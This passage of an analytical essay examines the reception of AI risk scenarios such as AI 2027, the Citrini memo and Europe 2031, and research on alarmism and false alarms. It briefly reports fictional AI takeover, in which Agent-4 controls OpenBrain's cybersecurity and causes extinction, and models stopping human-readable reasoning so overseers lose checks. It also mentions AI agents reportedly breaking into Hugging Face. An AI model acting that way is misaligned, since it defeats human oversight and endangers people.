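The plot partly supports him. Most diseases have cures by 2029, yet in 2030 a dozen engineered germs silently infect almost everyone, and nobody has an air filter or a test that catches them. A civilisation that can cover the icecaps with solar panels in a few months could presumably also put sensors and germ-killing lamps in its buildings.

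One possible reply to Buterin is that people in *AI 2027* no longer have defences of their own by 2030. AI designs and runs nearly everything they would use, and Agent-4 was already in charge of OpenBrain's cybersecurity in 2027. China's AI, the only one strong enough to raise the alarm, has joined the plot. If one AI controls the factories and laboratories before anyone suspects it, better medicine won't help much. But if several AIs with different owners stay loyal, or the dangerous one gains power slowly, Buterin's objection is strong. A reader who agrees with him could accept almost every date in *AI 2027* and still reject the extinction.

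The disagreement also affects policy. If defences can keep pace, governments should pay for clean air and secure software and let many companies have capable AI. In the slowdown ending, the president instead closes five rival projects and gives their chips to one company. On Buterin's argument, this removes AIs that might have helped to protect everyone if OpenBrain's went wrong. *AI 2040*, a later follow-up by the same authors, moves some way towards his position. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it recommends spreading power across more companies and countries, and that Kokotajlo wants AI companies to publish "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up the trained model).

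### What Vance took from it

*AI 2027* reached the vice-president and a much wider public at about the same time. On 15 May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat published a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Within a week he had published an interview with Vance, who said he had read the paper. Douthat asked whether the American government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too, and Americans could then find themselves enslaved to Chinese AI.

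Some readers took this answer to mean that *AI 2027* had failed completely with Vance, since it was supposed to make leaders take a pause seriously and he came away treating a pause as something that might help China win. Others think this is unfair, because Washington has seen almost every new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, and Vance still didn't dismiss the idea of a pause.

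The more hopeful reading is right that Vance's "I don't know" was noticeably less confident than his speech three months earlier, when he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. But Douthat, not Vance, brought up the pause. Vance might have given the same answer without having read *AI 2027*, since his worry about China was common in Washington.

Whatever he thought privately, the administration's policy didn't slow down. In July 2025 it published an AI plan entitled "Winning the Race".

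Vance's question about China is fair, and the story supports both sides of it. In October 2027, OpenBrain's leaders use competition with China as their reason for keeping Agent-4, and in the first ending that choice leads to everyone's death. In the second, America slows down on its own, loses its lead for a few months and regains it because it has five times as much computing power as China. This doesn't show that the real America could safely stop for a while, because the size of that advantage and the president's use of it were both chosen for the story. Still, a reader who concludes only that America mustn't fall behind has overlooked half of the story.

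*AI 2040* addresses Vance's worry more directly by proposing that each country verify that the other has slowed down. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending a good policy even to an audience that probably won't listen. The same article described the Trump administration as having only just come round to the idea of AI safety. Vance's reading of *AI 2027* a year earlier might have contributed to that, but much more capable models had come out since, and officials could have become worried just from watching what those models did.

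### The Citrini memo

Citrini published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on Sunday 22 February 2026. According to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*, its authors were James van Geelen, Citrini's chief executive, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor. They wrote it as a memo from June 2028 looking back on the crisis. In the preface, which appears in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, they call it "a scenario, not a prediction" and say its only purpose is to model a possibility that people had neglected. They hoped to prepare readers better for unlikely but very large losses.

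The AI in this scenario works as well as its makers had promised, and this causes the trouble. Companies replace office workers with AI agents. The workers find worse jobs or none, and spend less. Companies that sell to them lose revenue, so they cut costs by buying more AI and laying off more people. Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) quotes the memo's name for this loop, an "intelligence displacement spiral".

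Many businesses also lose their customers. The memo's premise is that a large part of the American economy makes its money from human limitations. People renew a subscription because they can't face comparing prices, or pay a card fee because avoiding it is a nuisance. AI agents don't have these limitations and look for the cheapest option every time. The damage then spreads to finance. America's $13 trillion of home mortgages depend on borrowers keeping their incomes, and private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, starts to break down.

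In the memo, the S&P 500 index of American shares has fallen 38 per cent from its peak by June 2028. *Is the Global Intelligence Crisis a Crypto Opportunity*, a Baseline Crypto newsletter, gives the peak as about 8,000, which would put the index near 5,000 after the fall, and the unemployment rate as 10.2 per cent. These figures are bad but not unprecedented, since American unemployment reached 10 per cent in 2009 and shares fell by more than half between 2007 and 2009. The cause is unusual, because those earlier losses came from bad loans rather than from a technology that worked.

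*AI 2027* starts from much the same assumption about what AI agents can do but predicts the opposite for investors. Share prices rise 30 per cent in 2026, and in both endings the economy grows extremely fast while the government looks after people who lose their jobs. The two stories differ mainly in how quickly and generously the government shares out the gains, which depends on politics as much as on AI.

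### What moved share prices

Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reported three days later that that week's market dip "may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work ...". Both "may" and "partly" are needed because investors were also reacting that Monday to news about President Trump's tariffs, and fear of AI had already caused several sell-offs over the previous year.

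It might be possible to separate these causes. Tariffs mainly hurt companies that import goods or make them abroad, so they don't explain why software shares would fall more than most. Researchers could compare the companies the memo discusses with similar companies it leaves out. If shares in the first group fell further on the Monday, and hadn't been doing worse in the weeks before, the memo would be the most likely reason.

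Even this wouldn't show that investors believed the memo. A fund manager who thought it was ridiculous might still sell software shares if she expected other people to panic. Prices can therefore fall even when hardly any of the sellers find the story convincing. A government is less likely to act on a scenario its own members think is silly, so a fall in share prices is a poor guide to how persuasive the memo would be elsewhere.

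### Citadel Securities' rebuttal

Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms in America, published a reply within days. (One of the memo's authors had been an analyst at Citadel, a hedge fund with the same founder.) According to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the firm's main criticism was that the memo ignores basic macroeconomics. The firm pointed out that employers were advertising more jobs for software engineers. It also argued that new technology spreads slowly and that the cost of computing would limit how many workers AI could replace.

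The argument depends mostly on what happens to the money that companies stop paying in wages. Suppose they save $100 billion by replacing staff, and the former staff spend $80 billion less. If the companies cut their prices, customers have more to spend on other things. If they keep the savings as profit, their owners can spend the money or invest it, perhaps in more data centres. Total demand doesn't fall if owners and customers together spend or invest at least $80 billion of the savings. If they spend or invest only $30 billion and leave the rest idle, demand drops by $50 billion and the spiral can begin.

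History so far supports Citadel Securities, because new machines have made countries richer without starting a spiral of this kind. But the rebuttal is weaker than the headline about it suggests. Job advertisements from early 2026 are weak evidence about 2028, by which time the memo assumes that AI will be much more capable. Workers can also suffer for a long time without a collapse in demand. In the early decades of Britain's industrial revolution, output per worker grew while wages barely rose, a period economists call Engels' pause. The memo could be right about jobs even if it is wrong about shares, because a similar outcome would be bad for office workers and quite good for the S&P 500.

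### Europe 2031

On 11 June 2026 Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues published *Europe 2031*, an 18,000-word story that they said owed a great deal to *AI 2027*. The seven authors include think-tank researchers, AI scientists and investors, and their group had helped write European AI legislation and the German and Dutch national AI strategies. They said the story was "not meant to be a prediction" but that they wouldn't use the fictional format to deflect criticism. They had tried to make the events consistent and technically sound, and wanted to "shake the continent into action".

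Like the *AI 2027* team, they asked a professional writer to make a dry scenario readable, in their case Tom Chivers. The story opens with Caroline Dubois, a French policy worker in Brussels, and Christian Vogt, a German who has just moved his fast-growing AI company to Silicon Valley.

The first part retells events from January 2025 to June 2026. Europe misjudges how fast AI will advance, how large its effects will be, and how easily Europe can catch up. When the Chinese company DeepSeek builds a good model cheaply, for example, Europeans conclude that they don't need many chips. The scenario treats this as a mistake, because a company with more chips can also find more shortcuts like DeepSeek's. By mid-2026 Europe has 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power and America has 80 per cent.

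The invented part begins that August. In 2027 criminals use a powerful, freely downloadable model to launch a wave of ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. In 2028 the leading models stop reasoning in human-readable language, as they do in *AI 2027*, and European regulators lose their best means of checking them. In 2029 America rations its best AI by country, halving the allocation that most of Europe gets from American cloud companies. The European economy falls behind, and a year later an American AI company is buying struggling European carmakers and turning their plants into robot factories.

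In the scenario, Europe's last asset is ASML, a Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips. In 2031 Washington demands control of it, and the EU gives in under pressure. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* describes the American vice-president calling the leaders of the Netherlands, France and Germany and threatening to cut off their access to computing power.

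The scenario came out, by luck, one day before the American government restricted foreigners' use of one of Anthropic's models. European readers could see in the news a small version of what the story describes in 2029, when America rations its AI. According to The Parliament Magazine, the story went viral and was widely discussed in Brussels technology circles and at AI conferences around Europe.

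The restriction makes it hard to judge the effect of *Europe 2031*, because officials in Brussels would have been worrying about access to American AI that week even without the story. Officials in Washington can't have been reacting to it, since it was published the day before.

### Does the remedy deepen the dependence?

*Europe 2031* makes five recommendations. The largest is an enormous investment in chips, energy and data centres, with tens of gigawatts of computing in Europe. It says Europe can't build this alone and should do it with American companies. The other recommendations include a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan, and labour laws that let companies adopt AI while protecting the workers it replaces. Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* highlights the demand that Europe accept "ugly trade-offs"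 and stop betting on long shots.

This remedy could make Europe depend even more on the country it has been warned about. The scenario partly addresses this risk by placing the data centres under European jurisdiction and guaranteeing access to the best models by contract. A European court could stop an American owner from switching off a data centre in Rotterdam, but it couldn't make the owner send next year's model or chips. In the scenario, Washington halves Europe's computing allocation when it runs short, and a president prepared to do that would probably not be deterred by a contract. The guarantee would be much safer if Europe could withhold something in return, such as ASML's machines, and the scenario argues that Europe needs this kind of leverage more than self-sufficiency.

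The plot is also somewhat unfair to European AI providers. Its ransomware wave of 2027 hits the organisations that have switched to them, because their defences lag behind the best American ones. This is possible, but an author who favoured European providers could have written an episode in which America cuts off a model overnight and only organisations with a European one can keep working. Something a little like that happened on 12 June. A hospital choosing a supplier has to consider both dangers, but the scenario gives a chapter only to the first.

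Others worry about who will use the story. *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that American companies and officials are already exploiting the weakness of European technology to push for deregulation. It describes American diplomats in Brussels calling for a suspension of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. *Europe 2031* supports the act's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but a lobbyist could quote its account of Europe's decline and leave that out. *A scenario for the harmonised future*, a satire on Brussels, shows how easily this can happen. It calls the first part of the AI Act "the most enforceable law ever written", because no European company has the computing power to break it. It also mocks the EU's €200 billion AI fund, which *Europe 2031* dismisses as mostly repackaged money.

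Some members of the group have invested in European AI companies, which could gain from a public spending programme. The authors say they took no money from the AI industry and have no profit motive, and most of them worked on the story in their free time.

### Being read and changing a decision

There is some evidence that the right people read each of these scenarios, but its quality varies. Vance himself said he had read *AI 2027*. Baseline Crypto reports that the Citrini memo got more than 22 million views on X, but views mostly measure how often a post appeared on a screen. Some of the European Parliament's 720 members read *Europe 2031*, but it matters a good deal whether they sit on the committees that deal with AI.

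The memo probably had the quickest visible effect because investors can sell shares quickly without anyone's permission, and can buy them back later. To pause AI development, an American president would need to persuade his own officials and then China. A European computing programme would need money from many governments that often disagree. In both cases, a reader would have to stay alarmed for years, and several other people would have to share that alarm.

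Showing that a scenario had changed a decision of this kind would require specific evidence. For *Europe 2031*, a law requiring American companies to guarantee access to their best models in return for land and electricity would be better evidence than a general European plan for more data centres, especially if the officials who drafted the law had kept notes on where the idea came from. A general plan wouldn't be enough, because the EU had announced its €200 billion fund sixteen months before the scenario came out. For Vance, the evidence would be a memo from 2025 or 2026 in which he or his staff cited *AI 2027* as a reason to prepare for losing control of an AI.

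The most useful response to the Citrini memo would be for a regulator to ask large American banks to repeat their recession stress test with the job losses concentrated among lawyers, programmers and managers. The Federal Reserve already tests whether these banks could survive a recession with unemployment of around 10 per cent, so the memo's headline unemployment figure adds almost nothing. But lenders usually expect well-paid people with good credit records to keep up their mortgage payments even in a recession, and in the memo these people lose their incomes.

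## How audiences respond to the charge of alarmism

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that AI was progressing somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*, and that he now expected the big changes around 2030. The AI critic Gary Marcus responded in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the forecast had been badly reasoned, that such stories are "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, and that America had built its AI policy around a fantasy.

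People who call a warning alarmist may mean that it overstates the danger, that the speaker has an ulterior motive, or that the warning itself does damage. When Gladstone attacked *The Battle of Dorking*, he mainly meant that it did damage, and he allowed that such writers might be sincere. Evidence for one of these charges doesn't establish the others, because a speaker with an ulterior motive can still be right and an accurate warning can still do damage.

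The word "alarmist" may itself affect how audiences respond. Energy Live News' *Climate change labels confuse the debate* (2015) describes a review of the labels people use in arguments about climate change. Candice Howarth, a co-author of the review, said the labels describe only the extremes and leave out people in the middle. According to the review, such labels could divide people into "us and them" and lead them to ignore other views. No published experiment seems to have compared responses to the same warning with and without the label "alarmist". The nearest evidence comes from research on false alarms, attacks on scientists' motives and frightening climate messages.

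### False alarms and tornadoes

American weather forecasters have worried for years that people will stop taking shelter if too many tornado warnings are false alarms. They track the share of warnings without a tornado, called the false alarm ratio, which is about three in four.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of severe storms about what they had done when the warning came. Respondents greatly underestimated how common false alarms were. On a scale from 1 for "never" to 10 for "all the time", 65 per cent answered 1 or 2, although in most areas more than half the warnings were false.

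Yet people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to shelter or take other precautions. For each extra percentage point in a county's false alarm ratio, the odds of acting were about 2 per cent lower. If 60 people in 100 acted in one county, about 50 would act in an otherwise similar county with a ratio 20 points higher. Trainor and colleagues urged considerable caution about this result, which they believed was the first direct evidence of such a link. The result is also puzzling, because people can hardly be reacting to a rate they haven't noticed. They may have formed a habit of ignoring sirens without counting the false alarms, or the counties may differ in some way that the survey missed.

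Trainor and colleagues also asked people what a false alarm is. About 41 per cent described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, such as one for a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35 per cent described an unjustified warning, and some of them accused forecasters of lying. So people who agree that a warning was false may still disagree about whether anyone deserves blame for it.

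Other research on tornadoes is mixed. The economists Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with higher false alarm ratios. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that nearly 80 per cent of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false in the period before the deadly 2011 tornadoes. James Spann, a forecaster there, had "no doubt" that this had killed people. But *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which draws on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states, gives less support to the idea that false alarms make people complacent. Most earlier studies of hurricanes and floods found no such effect.

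Experiments with drivers have also had mixed results. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both fairly reliable and unreliable warning sounds. Some earlier simulator studies found that drivers followed reliable warnings more often, while others found no difference.

Whether people heed a warning may depend as much on how they understand it as on how often such warnings fail. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* says people become least willing to comply when they take each alert as a yes-or-no prediction and these predictions repeatedly fail. The paper suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire services do with their danger ratings. It notes that people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière to have been justified, although the feared eruption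 didn't follow. Failures to warn, as at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, caused lasting anger.

These findings apply only loosely to catastrophe scenarios. Someone in Alabama may get several tornado warnings in a year and spend a few minutes in the cellar for each. A government that heeds a warning about AI may have to give up years of economic growth, and there may never be a time when everyone agrees that the warning has failed. A story with a year in its title is more like a tornado warning, because readers know when to check it.

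### Why a prevented disaster looks like a false alarm

Forecasters count a tornado warning as a hit if a tornado comes and a false alarm if none does. This method works because taking shelter doesn't affect whether a tornado comes. If a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, the same method counts it as a false alarm.

The year 2000 computer problem is the standard example. Many programs stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might take "00" to mean 1900 and calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as minus 65. During the 1990s, experts warned that banks, power stations and hospitals could fail. Governments and companies checked and repaired their systems, at a cost usually estimated at $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. Very little went wrong when the date changed, though a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150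 pregnant women.

Sceptics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin concluded that much of the money spent on Y2K repairs had been wasted. They noted that few serious problems occurred in countries that had started late and spent little, such as Italy, or in the many small businesses that had done almost nothing. Engineers who had worked on the repairs, including Martyn Thomas in Britain, replied that they had found and fixed many real faults, and that people were mistaking their success for proof that the problem had never existed.

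The sceptics were right to look at countries that had done little, because a quiet night in a country that had repaired everything shows almost nothing about whether the danger was real. Suppose you thought there was an even chance that it was real, and that if it was, thorough repairs would prevent a disaster 95 per cent of the time. A quiet night would lower your estimate only to about 49 per cent. In a country that made no repairs, where a real danger would have left only a 10 per cent chance of a quiet night, it would lower your estimate to about 9 per cent.

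But even Italy was not a clean test, because it depended less on computers than America did and used software that American companies had already repaired. Organisations that had done nothing could also copy other people's repairs if something broke in January. Engineers could get better evidence by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired program and watching what happened. If a bank's program failed this test, the fault was real. Not every repair was justified, though, since many faults would have done no harm beyond printing the wrong date on a letter. Both sides could therefore be right, since some repairs may have prevented serious failures while others may have cost far more than they saved.

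The same difficulty affects lists of failed predictions. Palladium includes nuclear war among the technological disasters that never came, but the people who feared it also spent decades trying to prevent it. Still, their efforts may not be the reason it didn't happen. The article recalls that after 1918, fear of another great war helped produce the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships, but the war came anyway. For AI, the nearest equivalent to setting the clock forward is probably a test in which a model does something dangerous under controlled conditions, or an accident that stops short of disaster.

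### Attacks on the speaker's motives

Most people can't check a claim about smallpox or machine learning, so they have to decide whom to trust. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) tested how personal attacks on scientists affect people's evaluation of their claims. They gave 439 students a series of unfamiliar or invented scientific claims, such as one from a Dr Martinez that a chemical in foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with a sentence criticising the research or the researcher. The students rated each claim on a six-point scale.

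| What the extra sentence alleged | Average fall in support for the claim |
|---|---|
| The scientist had faked data in an earlier paper | 0.79 |
| The scientist had faked data in this research | 0.70 |
| The research had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 |
| A company that stood to gain had paid the scientist | 0.59 |
| Colleagues thought the scientist sloppy | 0.15 |
| The scientist's university had low standards | 0.07 |

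The differences between the top four could easily be due to chance, so telling students that a company had paid Dr Martinez did about as much damage as telling them his research was flawed.

This may be rational, because someone who is paid to find a benefit is more likely to report one. But the payment is only a reason to check the evidence for faults, such as a missing control group. The students had no way to check, and neither do most people who hear that AI companies' warnings double as a sales pitch. The effect on opinions about AI may be smaller than in the experiment, because many people already have views on AI, while the students had none on the foot powder.

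Campaigning seems to harm scientists' credibility less than they might fear. PsyPost's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) describes an experiment in which an invented scientist posted six kinds of statement on Facebook in favour of action on climate change. Five did not harm his credibility or that of his colleagues. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* reports a large experiment in which scientists who joined protests against oil and gas drilling were no less credible than those who only endorsed the protests. However, the protests did little to increase support for climate policy. After the March for Science in 2017, American liberals thought better of scientists and conservatives thought worse of them, changes that would cancel out in an average.

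NAAEE's *Perceived Motives of Scientists Affect Believability of Climate Science* summarises a study in which people responded best when a text did what they expected scientists to do, whether that was to inform or to persuade. A film-maker who openly wants a treaty may therefore lose little by pleading for one, while forecasters have more to lose if readers decide that they were campaigning.

Declaring one's values doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment in *Values in environmental research*, a scientist who studied BPA, a chemical in plastics, said he valued economic growth. Three of the four groups of participants then trusted him less. When he said he valued public health, the only group to trust him less was one that shared this priority and had read that BPA was harmful.

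A warning may be more effective when it comes from an unexpected messenger. In *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland showed 1,850 people an appeal about climate change and attributed it to scientists, military officials or the leaders of one of the two main parties. The appeal could be more effective when it came from military or Republican leaders, presumably because they are harder to accuse of exaggerating climate change to please environmentalists.

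### Can a frightening warning do damage?

The best-known evidence that dire warnings backfire comes from *Apocalypse Soon?*, a 2011 paper by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer of the University of California, Berkeley. They proposed that many people need to believe the world is fair and orderly. A forecast of innocent children suffering for their parents' emissions threatens this belief, and people can protect the belief by denying the forecast.

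In their first experiment, Feinberg and Willer measured how strongly 97 students believed in a just world, using statements such as "people get what they deserve". Each student then read an article about global warming. All the articles opened with the same facts, but half ended with an apocalypse and half with possible solutions. Jarrett (2011), in *Apocalyptic climate change warnings can be counter-productive*, reports that the apocalyptic ending made strong believers in a just world more sceptical about global warming. The hopeful ending made students less sceptical, however strongly they believed in a just world.

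The second experiment had only 45 participants. Some unscrambled sentences about justice prevailing, to bring the idea of a fair world to mind, and others unscrambled sentences saying that it often doesn't. Everyone then watched two campaign videos, one of which showed a train speeding towards a small girl. Matt Kaplan reports in *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* that the first group was 29 per cent more sceptical than the second and 21 per cent less willing to reduce their emissions.

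Everyone saw the same frightening videos, so this second result can't show that a milder video would have worked better. It suggests only that a belief in justice affects how people react to a frightening one. The first experiment compared two messages, but the hopeful article also offered solutions and the dire one didn't. The difference may have come from the missing solutions rather than the fear, which would fit what research on fear appeals found about efficacy. Medical Xpress' *Doomsday messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows* (2010) quotes a conclusion that fear appeals can backfire "especially when not coupled with a clear solution", which allows for this explanation.

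In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), including Feinberg, one of the original researchers, said the original experiments were too small to give reliable results. They proposed several replications with 6,860 people in total. Another finding on frightening climate messages has already failed to replicate. According to FORRT's *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, Skurka and colleagues repeated their own 2018 experiment on fear and humour with the same materials and couldn't reproduce its main effects.

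In the largest relevant experiment, dire messages raised people's willingness to share information about climate change by 12 per cent, more than any other messages did, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). But they reduced support for climate policies among sceptics, and support for tree planting in the whole sample. Some of the researchers, writing in Resilience, connected these results to the worry that telling people they are doomed may paralyse them. This reading seems to go a little too far, because sharing a warning is also a form of action, and none of the other messages increased tree planting.

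Keith Gaby, whose organisation had made the train video, told Kaplan that strong messages have a place in "activating people who are already with you". He added that one of its newer advertisements was aimed at Congress rather than the public. This defence works only if the intended audience is the one that sees the message. The people who share a terrifying film most eagerly already agree with it, and they may pass it on to the people it puts off.

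Public opinion can also turn against a warning for other reasons. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought concern about global warming was exaggerated rose from 31 per cent in 1997 to 48 per cent in 2010, while the scientific evidence grew stronger. Dire messages may have contributed, but so may the recession, party politics and the leak of climate scientists' emails in 2009.

### What happened to the date in AI 2027

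The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the date of one particular story, and the authors' median forecasts were later, as Pinker noted. *AI 2027* also claims that companies will use AI to speed up AI research, and that if they go too fast they will lose control of the result. That claim does not depend on the story's dates.

A forecaster can honestly name a most likely year that is earlier than her median. Suppose she gives superintelligence a 5 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 17 per cent in 2028, 13 per cent in 2029, 10 per cent in 2030 and 35 per cent later or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50 per cent. She also thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that superintelligence won't have arrived by the end of 2027. If it hasn't, and she has learned nothing else, she should move her median to 2030.

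The *AI 2027* team moved their dates later before 2027 had begun, so the passing of time can't be the whole explanation. They had revised their forecasting model, and AI had improved more slowly than in the story. In February 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in the story. That April they brought their forecasts forward again, and *AI 2040*, published in July, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless governments delay it.

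If events kept moving at 65 per cent of the pace in AI 2027, the superhuman coder it predicts for March 2027 would arrive around March 2028, and the superintelligence it predicts for December 2027 would arrive around May 2029. This calculation is crude because the later stages depend on AI speeding up research. The delay will grow if that feedback is weaker than AI 2027 assumes, but progress could catch up with the scenario's timeline if it is stronger.

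Marcus and Kokotajlo agree on more than Marcus's headline implies. Marcus wrote that events exactly like those in *AI 2027* had "some very small probability", and Kokotajlo had called that probability "extremely small". They differ much more over the general direction. Marcus concluded from Kokotajlo's new estimate that AGI was not going to come in Trump's second term "and never was". But that estimate, a median of around 2030, leaves a substantial chance of an earlier arrival, and the term doesn't end until January 2029, so Marcus's prediction is also unresolved.

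The critics' best complaint is still Pinker's, that the title "AI 2027" makes that year look like the authors' forecast. Marcus says that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI policy, was furious about having been "sold a bill of goods". This is a critic's paraphrase of one official, but it suggests that naming a date can damage trust. Some readers will treat a revised forecast as a false alarm, much as some people in tornado-prone areas think every false warning was unjustified.

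Defenders can reply that the predicted direction still looks right, since AI companies now use AI for much of their own research. This is reasonable, but a predicted direction without a date is very hard to refute. AI 2027 could make its forecast easier to test by stating what would count against it, such as AI doing most of the work at a leading company for two years without progress speeding up much.

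Studies of how people respond when experts admit mistakes have had mixed results. *No harm in being self-corrective* found that the public saw researchers as more trustworthy and credible when they criticised their own work and planned to improve it. But it also cites an earlier experiment in which people trusted psychology less after hearing about proposed reforms. During the covid pandemic, Rafkin and colleagues found that drawing attention to changes in official guidance lowered the CDC's credibility. So a forecaster who publicly grades her own predictions may gain credibility with some readers and lose it with others. It probably helps if she admits errors before her critics point them out.

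### The warnings of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards an AI that could improve itself. He put the chance of catastrophe at about 10 per cent. On 9 September, a presenter on the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton about a similar estimate by Evan Hubinger. The presenter said "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton called it "not unreasonable".

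In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball found the reaction odd because Coxon had said nothing new. Bostrom had published a book on the danger in 2014, Stephen Hawking had warned about it repeatedly, and governments had held summits on it. Ball thought Coxon's posts might have been the final straw for people already uneasy about AI. He also objected that journalists had assumed the people who build a technology know best what it will do. The criticism is fair, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at estimating the odds of extinction.

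Mark O'Connell spent months with people who feared AI, and published a book about them and others in 2017. He didn't believe them then, and about a decade later he wrote in The Irish Times, "I don't buy it now any more than I did 10 years ago." He accepted that AI had become far more powerful, and he took seriously the news that people had tried to use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to make biological weapons. But he thought predictions of apocalypse served the industry's need for investment, and he read them mainly as a metaphor for what capitalism does to people.

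The charge about motives is hard to apply to Coxon, who had resigned from the company he was criticising. He resembles the unexpected messengers in Bolsen and colleagues' experiment more than an executive looking for investors. But O'Connell reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly agreed with Coxon's assessment. Listeners who suspect marketing could take Amodei's agreement as confirmation, while others could take it as a rare admission.

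The message was at least ten years old, so the reaction must have been partly due to other causes. Fiction may be one, because *AI 2027* and decades of films had given people a picture of what Coxon meant. Ball thinks the industry exploited this long history of stories about intelligent machines. But those stories were also available in 2025, when the vice-president read *AI 2027* and the administration went on to publish a plan for winning the race. By September 2026, AI had become much more capable, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July, and someone inside the industry had given up his job over the danger.

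Real events and insiders' testimony therefore seem to have done more than fiction to cause the alarm of that autumn, although the only evidence for this is the timing. The break-in and Coxon's resignation came so close together that it is hard to say which mattered more, and either might have attracted little public attention without the other. Fiction may have influenced how people understood both, which would explain why so many reports said the agents had "gone rogue".

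Pollsters could separate some of these causes by asking identical questions at the right times. A rise in concern between June and August would point to the break-in, and a further rise in late September would point to the resignation and the coverage that followed. Pollsters would also have to ask what people had heard about. Someone who names the break-in but has never heard of *AI 2027* can't have got their opinion directly from the story. Pollsters should ask separately whether people think the danger is exaggerated, as Gallup did for global warming, because concern can rise among some people while suspicion rises among others.

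Coxon can expect people to call him an alarmist even if his estimate is exactly right. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by the end of the decade means a 90 per cent chance that people will be able to point out in 2031 that none occurred. If the companies have slowed down by then, people will probably argue about whether the slowdown prevented a catastrophe, as engineers and economists still argue about whether computer repairs prevented serious failures in 2000.
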